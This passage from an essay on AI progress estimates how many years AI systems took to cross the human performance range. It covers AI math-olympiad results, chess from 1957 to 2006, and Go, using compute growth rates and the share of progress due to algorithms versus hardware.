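The gap between o1 and the perfect scores is 33 IQ points, or 2.2 SDs. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, that is a width of 1.8 OOMs, which takes 1.6 years to cross at the combined rate and 2.8 years at the physical rate. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so the actual interval was a little under two years. This result favours the combined rate more clearly than any other language-model comparison here.

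It is still not strong evidence. Greenblatt based the 1.2 SDs partly on how successive OpenAI models did on AIME, so the width is not fully independent of the progress it is supposed to predict. The table also mixes different kinds of systems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program specialised in formal proofs, came within a point of a gold medal in July 2024, before the o1 preview was released. If a crossing is strictly defined as running from the first AI to reach the bottom of the range to the first to reach the top, AIs had already covered most of the range by then. The rarities are also calculated among all Americans of the right age, few of whom ever train for an olympiad, so contestants look more exceptional than they would among people with the same training.

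### Forty-nine years of chess

Games have a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at about 49 years. The crossing starts in 1957 with Alex Bernstein's program, the first complete chess program, which seems to have played at about 800 Elo, a human beginner's level. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was at 2851.

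Both the start and the end of this period are debatable. The starting rating of 800 comes from a chart without a traceable source, and another chart shows a machine above 1000 in around 1950. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and counting that as the finish gives 40 years. AI Impacts chose the later date because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall.

The thirty years that AI Impacts reports for Go is a minimum, because early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no official ratings to show when they passed human beginners. The crossing took at most 49 years, since the first program dates from 1968 and the crossing ended in 2017.

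These times are all longer than those in the table at the start of this section, where even a range of 4 OOMs takes less than seven years. One reason is that computing power grew more slowly. It grew by 0.14 OOMs a year for chess programs and, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by 0.29 (95% a year) for Go programs, compared with about 0.65 for the training compute of the largest AI models now.

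Those game figures measure search compute, the computing power a program uses to examine possible moves during a game, not training compute. Most of the chess programs in this history had little or no training in the modern sense. Programmers wrote the rules for judging a position, and a faster computer let the program look further ahead. Converting a width in search compute into a crossing time therefore requires the growth rate of search compute. The 1 to 3 OOMs that Davidson read from AlphaGo Zero is a width in training compute, so it was not a prediction of the thirty years that Go programs took.

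### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The game records are more useful for estimating the share of progress that came from better algorithms, because that share does not depend on the overall speed of progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, machine learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. It found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In the notation used above, $a$ was between $0.5c$ and $c$, so algorithms cut the time that hardware alone would have needed by 33% to 50%. The usual rates for language models today give a reduction of 42%.

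Applying that ratio to the growth of search compute gives approximate divisors for the period:

| | Hardware, OOMs a year | Algorithms, OOMs a year | Combined | Measured crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.21 to 0.28 | About 49 years |
| Go | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.44 to 0.58 | Over 30 years |
| Language models now | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.13 | |

If search compute and chess software had improved at the combined rate in the last row, the 49-year crossing would have taken 9 to 12 years. Much of the difference between slow crossings in games and fast ones in language models therefore comes from the growth rate. The rest must come from the compute width or the methods available at the time.

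Grace finds that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for about half. The estimate of hardware's share is very noisy, but a rough calculation supports its general size. Chess programmers' rule of thumb is that doubling a computer's speed adds 60 Elo points, or about 200 per OOM. With the program held fixed, the climb from 800 to 2851 is then a little over 10 OOMs wide. Hardware growing by 0.14 OOMs a year would take 73 years to make that climb, and equal gains from software would cut the time to 37 years. The real crossing took 49 years, which is consistent with software having saved about a third of the time.

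The answer depends heavily on the number of Elo points per OOM. An older estimate is that a computer six times as fast can look one level deeper, meaning one more move by either player. Experiments in the 1970s found each level worth about 200 points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000. Together these give 257 points per OOM, which lowers the share saved by software to about 14%. But the same experiments found smaller gains above 2000, where much of the range lies, and smaller gains per OOM make software's share larger.

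The same calculation fails for Go. Two programs tested in 2008 gained roughly 100 Elo points from each doubling of computation, or about 330 per OOM. At that slope, the 2,800 points between an intermediate amateur and the best player span 8.4 OOMs, and hardware alone would have crossed them in 29 years. That leaves no contribution from software, which cannot be right. Both programs chose moves by playing out many random games, an approach that only began to transform computer Go in 2006. Their slope therefore applies to a method that programmers lacked for most of the thirty years, and it flattens as computation increases.

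Go also shows how uneven a crossing can be. Programs improved by about one stone of handicap a year over three decades. But in a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another stretch it did not fall for three years. A growth rate taken from either stretch would have poorly predicted progress over the three decades.

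### Why the chess record can seem to leave no room for software

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. These percentages measure how closely the programs lie to a straight line of rating against computing power. The remaining 12% in chess is therefore not an estimate of how much algorithms contributed to progress, and it can't be compared with Grace's half. Later programs had better software as well as faster machines, so the line includes much of what software added, and a width read from it reflects the historical combination of the two.

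Comparisons on equal hardware show that software mattered. A modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later by examining 200 million positions a second. Grace notes that the best program in 2013 was rated 256 points above the best of 2006 with the same number of processors, though nearly all of that gain came in a single jump.

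Even with perfect records, algorithms' share of progress would depend on the computers used for the comparison. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old and a new program. The first runs the old program on its original hardware and tests how little computing power the new one needs to beat it. The second runs the new program on modern hardware and tests how much the old one needs to keep up. For example, the new program might win with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, a gain of 2 OOMs, while the old one might need 10,000 times the modern hardware's, a gain of 4. If hardware had improved by 4 OOMs in between, algorithms would account for a third of the progress by the first match and half by the second.

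The gap arises because programmers design each program for the machines of its day. This is a form of the scale dependence found in language models. If a forecaster measures a width by extending an old program's curve to the best human level, the width already includes all the extra computing power that the old program would waste, so the forecaster needs the result of the second match.
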